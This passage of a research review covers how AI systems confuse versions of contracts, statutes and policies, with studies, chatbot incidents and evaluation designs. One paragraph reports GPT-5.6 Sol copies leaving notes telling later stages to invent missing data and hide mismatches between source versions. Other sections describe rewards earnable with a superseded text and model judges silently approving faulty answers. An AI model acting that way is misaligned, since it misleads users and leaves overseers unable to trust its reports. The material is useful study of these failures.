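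| System | Reciting the right version | Average of the other six tasks | Six unfamiliar exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained and without tools | 36.4 | 33.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepPlanner, a trained agent with web search | 54.0 | 36.7 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without tools | 63.3 | 48.4 | 66.4 |
| LegalSearch-R1 | 96.7 | 49.1 | 63.7 |

The high recitation score is less impressive because the statute collection contains the text that the agent has to recite. On the other six tasks, the agent roughly matched a much larger model that had no tools.

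It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training. The other search agents trained on the same questions, but each lacked at least one of LegalSearch-R1's tools, and the comparison has no untrained model with all of them. Fan and colleagues also trained a version without the statute search, and its average reward at the end of training was 0.47, compared with 0.56 with the full set of tools. That experiment removed the whole statute collection, so it can't show what the date filter contributed.

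The paper's abstract also reports an improvement of 57.7% to 80.3% in "temporal consistency". This appears to count searches that included a date rather than correct answers. LegalSearch-R1 made up to 537 dated searches, the highest count among rival systems was 227, and 1 − 227/537 is 57.7%. Including a date in a search is good practice, but the date could be wrong.

An agent rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward using the wrong version whenever both versions give the same result. The recitation task can also reward the wrong version. An attempt earned the full reward if its similarity to the correct text was at least 0.95, measured by the longest sequence of characters the two share in order, allowing for gaps. Suppose an amendment replaced 5 characters in an article of 200. The old and new texts would share 195 characters, giving a similarity of 0.975, so an agent that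 recited the superseded version would earn the full reward. Such an amendment could have been included, because the students chose provisions in which either more than 20% of the text had changed or the meaning had clearly changed, and replacing five characters can be enough to change the meaning.

The training also never rewarded the agent for asking which date mattered. The statute collection excludes court decisions, and all the questions concern Chinese law.

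### Attention masks between training documents

LegalSearch-R1 learned to choose what to read. Other researchers have changed how a model processes documents during its original training.

Developers usually train language models on sequences of a fixed length. Most documents are shorter than that, so software packs several into one sequence, with a marker between them. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, so it may predict a line of code partly from an unrelated news story. A *document mask* prevents this by limiting attention to earlier tokens in the same document.

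Zhao, Qu and colleagues measured the effect in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) by training models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, masks lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.07 to 8.08, but made training about 4% slower.

The same researchers tested whether the marker alone was enough to separate documents. They placed an unrelated 256-token document before another document and measured the models' attention to each. At 256 tokens into the second document, models trained without masks still directed 45% to 52% of their attention to the unrelated one. That is about its share of the text up to that point, so the marker had little effect as a boundary.

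Masks are still in use. *KORMo* (2025) reports adopting them for an open Korean model after average test scores rose from 43.4% to 44.5%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with masks and restarting the numbering of positions at each document. *UltraLLaDA* (2025) compared masks with simple markers in diffusion models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. Markers were sufficient at moderate lengths, but masks gave the most robust results when a very long sequence contained many documents.

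Models make some use of visible boundaries between parts of a text. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, deleted the lines that announce a new part, such as chapter headings. Five models then predicted the following prose less accurately, but changing only the formatting of those lines had no effect. This suggests that a plain line such as "Contract with Birch" may help more than elaborate markup, although headings inside a book differ greatly from boundaries between two similar contracts.

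Document masks normally apply only during training, so an assistant answering a question can still attend to all the retrieved documents at once. Some of the benefit of training with masks may carry over to this setting. Zhao and colleagues gave their models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The models trained with masks did better than those trained on random mixtures when the right passage was near the beginning or middle. But the other passages were irrelevant, not competing versions of the right one.

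### What masks cost when a question needs two documents

HotpotQA is a widely used test whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Zhao and colleagues' models scored 10.5% on it after training on random mixtures and 12.6% after training with masks. The best score, 14.5%, came from packing related documents together without masks. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which masks helped with unrelated documents and attention between related ones improved the model's predictions.

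Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) examined the drawback more directly in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They trained existing models further on the articles that HotpotQA's questions are based on, then asked those questions without supplying the articles, so the models had to answer from memory. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at two batch sizes (the number of sequences processed together).

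| Training sequences | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One article each | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Two related articles, with a mask | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| Two related articles, no mask | 63.7% | 65.7% |

Masking eliminated the benefit of packing for the larger batch but only about half of it for the smaller one, although Prato and colleagues conclude that the benefit disappears.

Packing too many related articles together caused a different problem. The models had to recall the relevant articles before answering. When Gemma recalled the right title, it got the article's content wrong 16% of the time after training on single articles and 47% after training on groups of ten. The researchers suggest that the model had learned blended patterns instead of a separate memory of each document. But on their other set of questions, the error rate was lower for groups of ten than for single articles.

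Two revisions of a procedure are about as closely related as documents can be. Training a model on them side by side might teach it the differences, or might lead it to mix them up. None of these experiments used successive versions, so they don't show which is more likely.

### Document identifiers

A model that answers from memory has no retrieved passage to cite. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) proposed giving every training document a unique identifier. The model first learns from the documents and their identifiers. It then practises answering questions about some of the documents and citing the identifier of the document that supports each answer. The test questions cover documents left out of the practice questions, to check whether the model learned to link facts to sources in general.

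As with the set IDs of drug labels, an identifier shared by several versions would not be enough to prevent version conflation.

In a newer system, *MSA* (2026), the model generates the identifiers of the documents it needs, and software then loads their original text. This leaves a record of the model's selections, which an operator could check. The model can repeat the process, because it often has to read one document before it can identify the next. Without the repeated rounds, the system's HotpotQA score fell by 19.2%. But a wrong choice in an early round can lead to more errors in later ones.

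### Encoding each passage separately

A model can also process retrieved passages separately when it answers. As it reads, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, in the *KV cache*, and uses them to look up earlier text when it processes later tokens. Normally, the cache for the second passage also reflects the first. If software computes each passage's cache separately, no passage affects how the model encodes another, and the software can reuse the caches for later questions.

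The main purpose of caching documents separately is speed, but simply joining the caches can badly damage performance. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) compares three ways of giving a Mistral model the same 90 retrieved passages, using three tests. Questions in one test, Natural Questions, usually need only one passage, while those in the other two need several.

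| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages in one prompt | 64% | 28% | 76% |
| Separate caches, merged | 27% | 11% | 38% |
| Corallo and Papotti's method | 65–66% | 34–36% | 80–81% |

Merged caches scored about half as well even on questions that one passage could answer, so the loss wasn't limited to questions that require combining sources.

Corallo and Papotti's method keeps the caches separate. The model runs once for each passage, and each run scores every possible next token. The software adjusts each run's scores for the relevance of its passage, chooses the token with the highest score from any run, and adds it to the answer in every run. It then repeats the process for the next token.

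This works well for HotpotQA because the answer can draw first on one article and then on another. For the same reason, separate encoding does not prevent merged answers. If the passages came from the contracts with Alder and Birch, the software could take "60 days" from Birch's contract and, a few words later, "2%" from Alder's. An operator could prevent that by admitting only passages that apply together, or by requiring the whole answer to come from one run. The second option would rule out the correct answer about Alder's September invoice, which needs two documents.

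The latest work, *CacheRepair* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), tries to restore the missing connections by training a small extra network to predict how each cache would have differed if the model had read the passages together. Across three models and four sets of questions, its largest versions scored 2.1 to 26.1 percentage points higher than separate caches without repair. This is clearly an improvement for questions that need several documents. With two near-identical contracts, the repair might also restore the interference that separate encoding removed, but the experiments did not test this.

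These systems encode each chunk separately, and a chunk may lack the parties and the date. An operator who wanted to keep documents apart would need to encode each document, or each version, as a whole.

### Teaching a model to report what influenced it

Some wrong answers would be much easier to catch if a model could accurately list the documents its answer depended on. If an assistant told Alder "this answer relies on the contract with Birch", Alder could see the mistake. Software could also catch it by comparing the listed documents with the ones that apply to the customer, which an ordinary citation check does not do.

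Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to give such reports. They first tested whether a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, had influenced an answer by removing it and asking the same question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or if the model had rejected the suggestion. They discarded the unclear cases.

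They then changed only the last line of the model's original response, so that the line named the information if it had been influential and read "none" otherwise. Finally, they trained the model on the corrected responses. This method, which they call CREDIT, needs no human labels.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cases with influence and cases without. A model that guesses scores 0.50. On user suggestions, training raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. GPT-5.5, for example, named the suggestion in 55% of cases where it had an influence and 23% of cases where it did not.

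Results were weaker with two conflicting pieces of information, the situation closest to having two versions of a document. Training raised the three models' scores from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

The training also had to cover several kinds of information. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search tools and other software, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

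Training taught Qwen3-8B to disclose when a user's false suggestion had influenced its answer, but it did not make the answers more accurate. When a user suggested something false, the model answered correctly 59% of the time before training and 57% afterwards. Similarly, a model could truthfully report that it used a superseded contract and still give Alder the wrong due date.

The removal test would also need adapting for collections with overlapping documents. Suppose a prompt contains Alder's master agreement and a summary of it, and both give the 2% fee. Removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test would label both as having no influence. It would have to remove them together to detect that the answer depends on them.

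### Where a source report comes from

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, when asked for their source, did not look at the documents again to find the one that matched their answer.

In one test, the prompt contained the false sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo." The models answered "Tokyo", as instructed, and would normally report that the answer came from the document. After the models answered, but before asking them for the source, the researchers deleted the document from the KV cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one. The models' reports never changed, even though they could quote the replacement document when asked.

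The researchers then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". One run had a document that supported the answer, and the other had an irrelevant document. They copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. In every eligible case, the report switched to match the run that supplied the cache. The report therefore depends on something the model stored while it was answering.

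This doesn't show that source reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and report, and they could not tell what the stored state represents. The state may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. A model that can name the capital of France without the document may still report the document as its source because it was there.

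The models also had only two options, the document or their own knowledge, and naming one of several similar contracts is harder. Still, the result suggests that when an operator removes a superseded document after an assistant has answered, the assistant may just repeat its old report if asked to reconsider its source. Starting again with the right documents would be safer.

### A training set that labels merging as the error

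None of these studies trained a model on examples that mark merging as the mistake. Fan and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of zero, whether the agent had merged two laws, followed the wrong one or invented a rule. Zhou and colleagues' labels identify what influenced an answer, but not whether it should have influenced the answer.

A training set could pair the same two documents with questions that require them to be handled differently. The table uses Alder's master agreement (30 days to pay, 2% late fee) and its amendment (45 days for invoices issued on or after 1 July 2025). Both invoices in the table are for $10,000.

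| Question | Rewarded response | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paid its invoice of 1 September on 20 October. When was payment due, and what is the late fee? | 16 October, $200 | Needless separation |
| Alder paid its invoice of 15 June on 20 July. When was payment due, and what is the late fee? | 15 July, $200 | Merged answer |
| How many days does Alder have to pay this invoice? | "What is the date of the invoice?" | Guessing the version |
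| What percentage is Alder's late fee? | 2% | Asking when the date is irrelevant |

Applying the 45-day term to the June invoice would wrongly give a due date of 30 July and no fee. A model therefore fails the second question if it always combines the documents, and the first if it always uses only one. Without the fourth question, a model rewarded for asking might learn to ask every time.

Drug labels could supply similar sets. A model given the labels for Abraxane and solvent-based paclitaxel would need both to explain how their standard doses differ, but only the Abraxane label to give the Abraxane dose. If a nurse asked for "the paclitaxel dose", the model would be rewarded for asking which product the nurse has.

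The questions should be written so that each likely error leads to a wrong answer. A model could then rarely be right by luck, which would avoid much of the weakness in Fan and colleagues' reward. Small edits to the documents would provide a further check. For example, if the amendment allowed 50 days instead of 45, the September invoice would be due on 21 October and Alder would owe no fee, but the answer about the June invoice should stay the same.

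Reinforcement learning alone might not teach a model to ask for missing information. If none of its eight attempts includes a question to the user, every attempt receives zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. Developers would probably need to show it good clarifying questions first. They should also reward an agent for looking up the invoice date in a company database, since the customer then wouldn't have to provide it.

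Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that training only on contracts could teach a model habits that make it worse with other kinds of document. The training set should therefore also include statutes, drug labels and procedures, and some prompts in which neither document governs. Developers could use databases with validity dates to generate many of the questions where the model must not combine documents. Questions where it must combine them would need more expert checking, because dates don't show how much of an earlier document still applies.

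## Errors reported from systems in use

In early 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research were selling AI assistants to lawyers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the products. The error rates it reported are now out of date, but it shows in detail how an assistant can cite a real source for a wrong answer.

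### Legal research tools in 2024

The team wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions that the tools were known to fail. The correct answer to 70 of them depended on the place or the date, for example because a court had overruled an earlier decision. People with legal expertise marked all the tools' answers by hand. Another marker marked 48 of the answers again and agreed with the first verdict 85% of the time.

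Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if it cited a source that did not apply or did not support the answer. Their term therefore covers answers based on the wrong document as well as invented ones. LexisNexis used the word more narrowly, promising only that its links led to real documents, so an answer could meet that standard and still rely on an overruled case.

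| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Share of hallucinations involving inapplicable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

"Inapplicable authority" means a source from the wrong place or court, a source on the wrong statute, or one that a court has overruled. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all answers with this problem, which was 6% to 8% for each tool. That is 12 to 15 answers per tool, too few to rank the tools. Westlaw's higher overall rate came mostly from reasoning errors, such as reporting the opposite of what a court decided.

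The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and say their figures do not estimate how often lawyers encounter such errors in ordinary work. They could see which documents each tool retrieved, but not which passages the model received, so they often couldn't tell whether the search or the model had failed.

### Old rules with current citations

One answer from Lexis+ AI explained when California police may search a car for a driver's identity documents. It took the rule from *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A court normally has to describe a rule to overrule it, so the governing decision can contain the old rule in words very close to those of the question.

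Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake about abortion law. It gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited three articles. All three discussed the change, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

The same tool answered that courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, could bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The article it cited gave that as the federal rule but added that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had held it unconstitutional, an exception the tool left out. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, so the answer was wrong in April but right by July. Anyone who reuses these questions would have to update the answers.

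In another example, Lexis+ AI treated a binding decision as one opinion among several. It answered that the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia had not settled what employees must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim, and it listed rulings on both sides. One was the appeals court's own recent decision, which had settled the question. The rulings on the other side were older and came from lower courts.

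The published example closest to a merged answer came from Westlaw. When asked about a doctrine that lets one court decide every issue in a dispute, the tool stated the general rule correctly, with a citation, then added an exception without one. The search results below the answer included a Missouri appeals decision that contained the exception, but the state's Supreme Court had overruled the decision on that point. The answer therefore combined a current rule with a superseded exception, though both could have come from that one decision if it also stated the general rule.

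Magesh and colleagues saw many uncited statements of this kind. They suspect that Westlaw generated its answers first, added citations afterwards, and suppressed citations to cases its database marked as no longer good law. If so, the safeguard left the errors in the answers and removed the citations that would have exposed them.

LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon after the test, and the underlying models have improved greatly since. There is less public evidence about the products themselves. The journalist Joanna Goodman wrote in the *Law Society Gazette* in June 2026 that no reliable accuracy statistics exist for legal AI because the material is confidential. Vendors have also restricted testing. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh's team access to one product three times before the team's first results appeared, and LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated testing, so the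 team pasted in each question by hand.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

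In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

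The ruling does not establish whether the 90-day rule was invented, and there is too little information to classify the error. The chatbot might have taken the period from the rules for another kind of refund, which would make this a merged answer. It might have used an older bereavement policy, which would make it a wrong-document answer. An employee might also have written the reply and made a mistake. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many such chatbots still chose from prewritten replies, so it may not have used a language model.

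The tribunal may not have seen the governing document either. Air Canada relied on its tariff, which contains the contract terms for its flights, but did not supply the relevant part, so the adjudicator had to compare the chatbot's reply with a web page about the policy.

### A travel credit with two expiry dates

A 2026 case provides a better clue to the cause, although the account is second-hand. *This Week in AI Docs* (Ball, 2026), a newsletter issue sponsored by a seller of knowledge-management software, summarises a September report by the television station NBC 5 Chicago. United Airlines' chatbot told a customer that her $200 travel credit would last five years. A few weeks later, United emailed her that it would expire on 27 September 2026. She says United told her that the limit was one year and that it could not make an exception.

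United told the station that the chatbot had given her "the wrong information for her situation" and that the expiry date depends on how a customer received the money. That suggests a wrong-document answer, in which the chatbot applied the term for one kind of credit to another. If both terms are on the same page, it would be the same error within a single document. But in the statement Ball quotes, United doesn't confirm that any of its credits last five years, so the chatbot may still have invented the figure. Even if United's terms contain a matching figure, that wouldn't prove the chatbot used it, for the reason Feng gave about Medicaid limits.

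ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* describes a warranty company that admitted its chatbot had "miscommunicated" but refused to pay until a state consumer agency stepped in. That admission is too vague to show what kind of error the chatbot made.

### Someone else's key lime pie

Adam and Joanne Gallagher run a recipe site called Inspired Taste. Google's AI Mode is a search feature that writes its own answers. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the Gallaghers made a video comparing their key lime pie with one from a recipe that AI Mode had presented as theirs. The two recipes had different ingredients and instructions. In March 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Recipe Widget Sucks Searchers Into AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026) quoted a post in which the Gallaghers said AI Mode was still producing recipes "riddled with errors". They added that Google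 had begun to steer people towards AI Mode even when they searched for Inspired Taste by name.

A person who wants any good key lime pie recipe may be happy with one based on several sites, since no recipe is official. But for someone who asks for the Inspired Taste recipe, that page is the governing document. The quantities in a recipe also depend on each other, much like the steps for opening the pressure cooker. A filling may set with one cook's proportions of egg and lime juice but stay liquid with another's.

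The Gallaghers call these "Frankenstein" recipes, which implies that AI Mode combined several sources. That is likely but unproven, because the published accounts do not trace the ingredients to other sites. AI Mode might instead have copied one other recipe and put the wrong name on it, or made up some of the quantities.

Google responded to complaints from recipe writers by adding more links to their sites. Search Engine Roundtable doubted that this would solve the problem. Links make the original recipe easier to find, but they don't correct the version on the screen, and a cook who believes that version came from Inspired Taste has little reason to check the original.

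### Why merged answers may go unreported

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies. But the cases above can't show how often chatbots give wrong terms.

These cases are also unrepresentative. Both airline chatbots promised more than the company would honour, and both customers kept a screenshot and pursued the matter. The opposite error would probably have gone unnoticed, because a customer told that a five-year credit lasted one year would probably spend it early.

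Some legal errors are also more likely to be discovered than others. Goodman cites a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that had logged 1,598 court cases involving AI hallucinations by 9 June 2026, most of them about made-up case law. A made-up case is easy to expose because anyone who looks for it won't find it. In one recent English case, a judge queried a citation from the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a junior lawyer replied with a second inaccurate explanation from an AI tool.

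A clause from the wrong contract is harder to catch than an error in a court filing. Alex Smith of iManage said that opponents in court look for each other's mistakes, but an error in a contract may stay hidden until there is a dispute. David Howorth, a director at Avvoka, told lawyers to expect drafting that "looks like the correct work product" but is wrong for the matter. Both men work for companies that sell software to law firms, but their reasoning is sound.

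A made-up example shows how much this could distort the published record. Suppose that legal assistants produce 100 invented cases and 400 merged answers in a year, and that people notice and report half of the inventions but only 2% of the merged answers:

reported inventions = 100 × 0.50 = 50

reported merged answers = 400 × 0.02 = 8

Inventions would appear about six times as common as merged answers, even though merged answers were really four times as common. So we can't conclude from Charlotin's total that merging is rare. People may also report merged answers as inventions, since a customer who sees an unfamiliar rule can't easily tell whether the chatbot made it up or combined two real ones.

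The company that runs a system can find out more easily, because it can keep the retrieved passages and the model's working notes. Ball describes reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 about misbehaviour during training and evaluation. In one of them, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol left notes for later stages of their own work, with instructions to invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. A customer who saw only the finished answer would have had no sign that the versions differed. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual instances and do not measure how often such behaviour occurs.

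## How to test whether a system keeps documents apart

A company that stores its assistant's answers and retrieved passages still needs a way to identify answers that merge documents. Citation checks test each claim separately, so they miss errors in how an answer combines claims.

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had Llama-2-13b write a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man from American football. The model gave Hanley the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the other man's death year, 1970. A standard measure called FActScore gives the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it, even though it mixes two men.

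Chiang and Lee's measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. Human annotators applied this measure and the older one to 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama scored 94.8% on the older measure and 78.4% on the new one, while Tulu, another open model, scored 91.9% and 83.2%. The new measure put Tulu ahead because it was better at telling people apart, although Llama was better at copying sentences from its sources.

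Both models are obsolete, but the older measure is still flawed, and citation checks have the same flaw in principle. Chiang and Lee found no biographies that were well cited but still merged, because their models adequately cited only 55% to 73% of the text.

D-FActScore would need one change before it could test contracts or statutes. It allows only one source per group of claims, so it would reject the correct answer about Alder's September invoice, because that answer needs both the master agreement and the amendment. A tester should check each group of claims against the set of documents that apply together. For that invoice, the set includes Alder's two documents but not Birch's contract. Someone has to define the set for each question, since a tester can't infer it from the answer and its citations.

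Asking a language model to check the whole answer at once may not be enough. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested models on claims with several parts, where the source supported the most prominent part but contradicted another. The models accepted these claims more readily than claims with a single, simple error.

### Five things to measure

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of an answer that passes a citation check but could still mislead someone. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the appeal deadline is 30 days. An assistant says yes and correctly cites a rule that sets a 30-day deadline. But the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

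One proposal is to give separate scores for whether a source exists, supports the claim, applies to the place and date, and has the legal force that the answer gives it. It also includes scoring whether the system was right to answer, ask a question, warn the user or decline. A simpler set of five measures covers the errors that matter for keeping documents apart. The examples use Alder's and Birch's contracts.

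| Measure | What a good answer does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right governing document | Relies on the document and version that apply | Gives Alder 60 days, from Birch's contract |
| Right content | Reports that document accurately | Misreads 45 days as 54 |
| No merging | Joins only terms that apply together | Joins Birch's 60 days to Alder's 2% fee |
| No needless separation | Uses every document the question requires | Reads Alder's amendment alone and finds no late fee |
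| Request for missing facts | Asks for a fact that would change the answer | Assumes 45 days without knowing the invoice date |

The last measure needs careful rules, because a system could avoid every false statement by refusing to answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their scoring on answers they wrote by hand, three for each of six legal questions. All 18 answers relied on real, relevant sources, but only seven were suitable responses. Five others were overconfident, and six were refusals that withheld useful information. These figures don't show how often real systems fail, since the researchers designed the answers to illustrate the scoring.

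In one test question, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. A good reply explains the usual steps and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice. Under the proposed rules, a system that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero for its response. One that refuses to answer at all, when it could have given a limited answer, gets only partial credit. A test should also include the same question with the location and date filled in, so that a system can't score well by always asking for them.

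Testers should ask such questions in several languages. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the language of a question affects which country's rules a chatbot assumes. A tenant in Texas who writes in Spanish might therefore get a fluent answer based on the law of Mexico or Spain.

### Questions that reveal the source

Feng's Medicaid study showed that a wrong figure often matches several documents. Testers who write their own documents can avoid this by choosing terms so that each likely error produces a different answer.

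Suppose one contract allows 30 days to pay with a 2% late fee, and another allows 60 days with a 5% fee. A customer under the first contract pays a $10,000 invoice after 75 days. The tester asks the system how many days late the payment was and what fee is due. The correct answer is 45 days and $200. An answer of 15 days and $500 comes from the wrong contract, while 45 days and $500, or 15 days and $200, mixes terms from both. Unusual terms, such as 37 days and 2.3%, would make accidental matches less likely.

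With real records, testers can't choose the terms, but they can select questions for which the competing documents differ in at least two facts.

### A test of model judges

Some operators have a second language model, called a *judge*, check each answer before the user sees it. They may also give the judge a record of which documents have replaced others, but such records often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tests what judges do when the record omits a replacement.

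They used internet standards called RFCs, whose publisher keeps an index of replacements. For example, RFC 6342, a document on mobile networks, replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011. The researchers chose 48 replacements and wrote questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this subject?" For each replacement, they prepared four answers for the judge to check:

- A *fault* cites the old standard for a date after its replacement.
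- A *control* correctly cites the new standard for the same date.
- A *date control* cites the old standard for a date before the new one existed, so it is correct.
- A *decoy* cites a different standard, which a newer one updated without replacing. It is still in force, so this answer is also correct.

A judge that flagged every old document would catch all the faults but fail the date controls. One that flagged any document with a newer one on the same subject would fail the decoys.

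The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, that the cited standard had been replaced.

With a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. These scores are weak evidence of the judges' ability, because a program that looked up each standard in the record would also have caught all 48.

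The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as "in force". They also tried three other ways of presenting the same gap. The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts without a record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
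|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In almost every miss, the judge approved the answer without flagging a problem, so an operator would have had no sign that the texts and the record conflicted.

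The result was similar when the researchers deleted a second random set of 24, 12 of which were also in the first set. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0.

A false statement in the record can't fully explain why the judges stopped catching some faults, because they still missed most of those faults when the record used the literally true wording "No replacement recorded". It is also reasonable to rely on what looks like an official record if nothing suggests that it has gaps. In a further run, the researchers let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. The lack of a suitable reply option may therefore explain some of Gemini's silent approvals, but it doesn't explain those of the other judges.

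### Warnings and false alarms

The warning restored nearly all the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also returned to its earlier level, but it had lost so few catches that the improvement could be due to chance. Gemma recovered only five of the 13 catches it had lost. But false alarms also returned. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly described as no longer valid.

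| Judge | Texts without a record | Record says "in force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about every decoy, and the warning mentioned only missing replacements. Shah and colleagues conclude that three of the judges probably went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

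An operator could avoid this by keeping the two checks separate. A program would look up the cited document in the record, the judge would read only the texts, and the system would flag an answer if either found a replacement. The researchers did not test this arrangement, but their counts show what it would have caught. The program would find the 24 replacements still in the record, and the judge would add those it caught from the texts. Together they would catch 47 of 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. Judges that saw the incomplete record without a warning caught 25, 33, 33 and 23, in the same order. Adding the warning works about as well as separating the checks for the three stronger judges, but with Gemma the separate checks would catch eight more faults. The separate checks would raise the same number of false alarms on decoys as a judge that reads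 only the texts.

In an earlier pilot, the date controls revealed a flaw in the judge, Qwen 2.5 32B. It caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of 48 correct answers about earlier dates, so it was mostly rejecting old documents. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five.

Recording the judge's reason was just as important. When Claude had only the texts, it objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but never because it believed the cited standard had been replaced. Counting every objection as a false alarm would have made Claude seem much worse at checking whether documents are current.

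The judges may do worse on contracts than on internet standards, because a contract amendment may look nothing like the original. A new standard often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces, and the judges seem to have used that resemblance as evidence. Every decoy they flagged had a newer document with a nearly identical title. Of the 15 faults where the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 from the texts alone, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught seven and Gemma caught two.

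The test also covers only whole documents that another document has replaced, so it doesn't show whether judges can detect merged answers or mistakes about partial amendments. An AI assistant from Claude's developer helped design and analyse the test, but the answer key came from the standards' publisher. An earlier version, on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, relied on an answer key built with AI. People reviewed 60 of its cases and reached a different outcome in 18. None of the main findings are based on that version.

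### Scoring by fixed facts or by a model

Cymbler and colleagues avoided judges altogether in their French tax test. They reduced each correct answer to small facts called *nuggets*, which a program can find by matching text or numbers:

score = required facts found ÷ required facts

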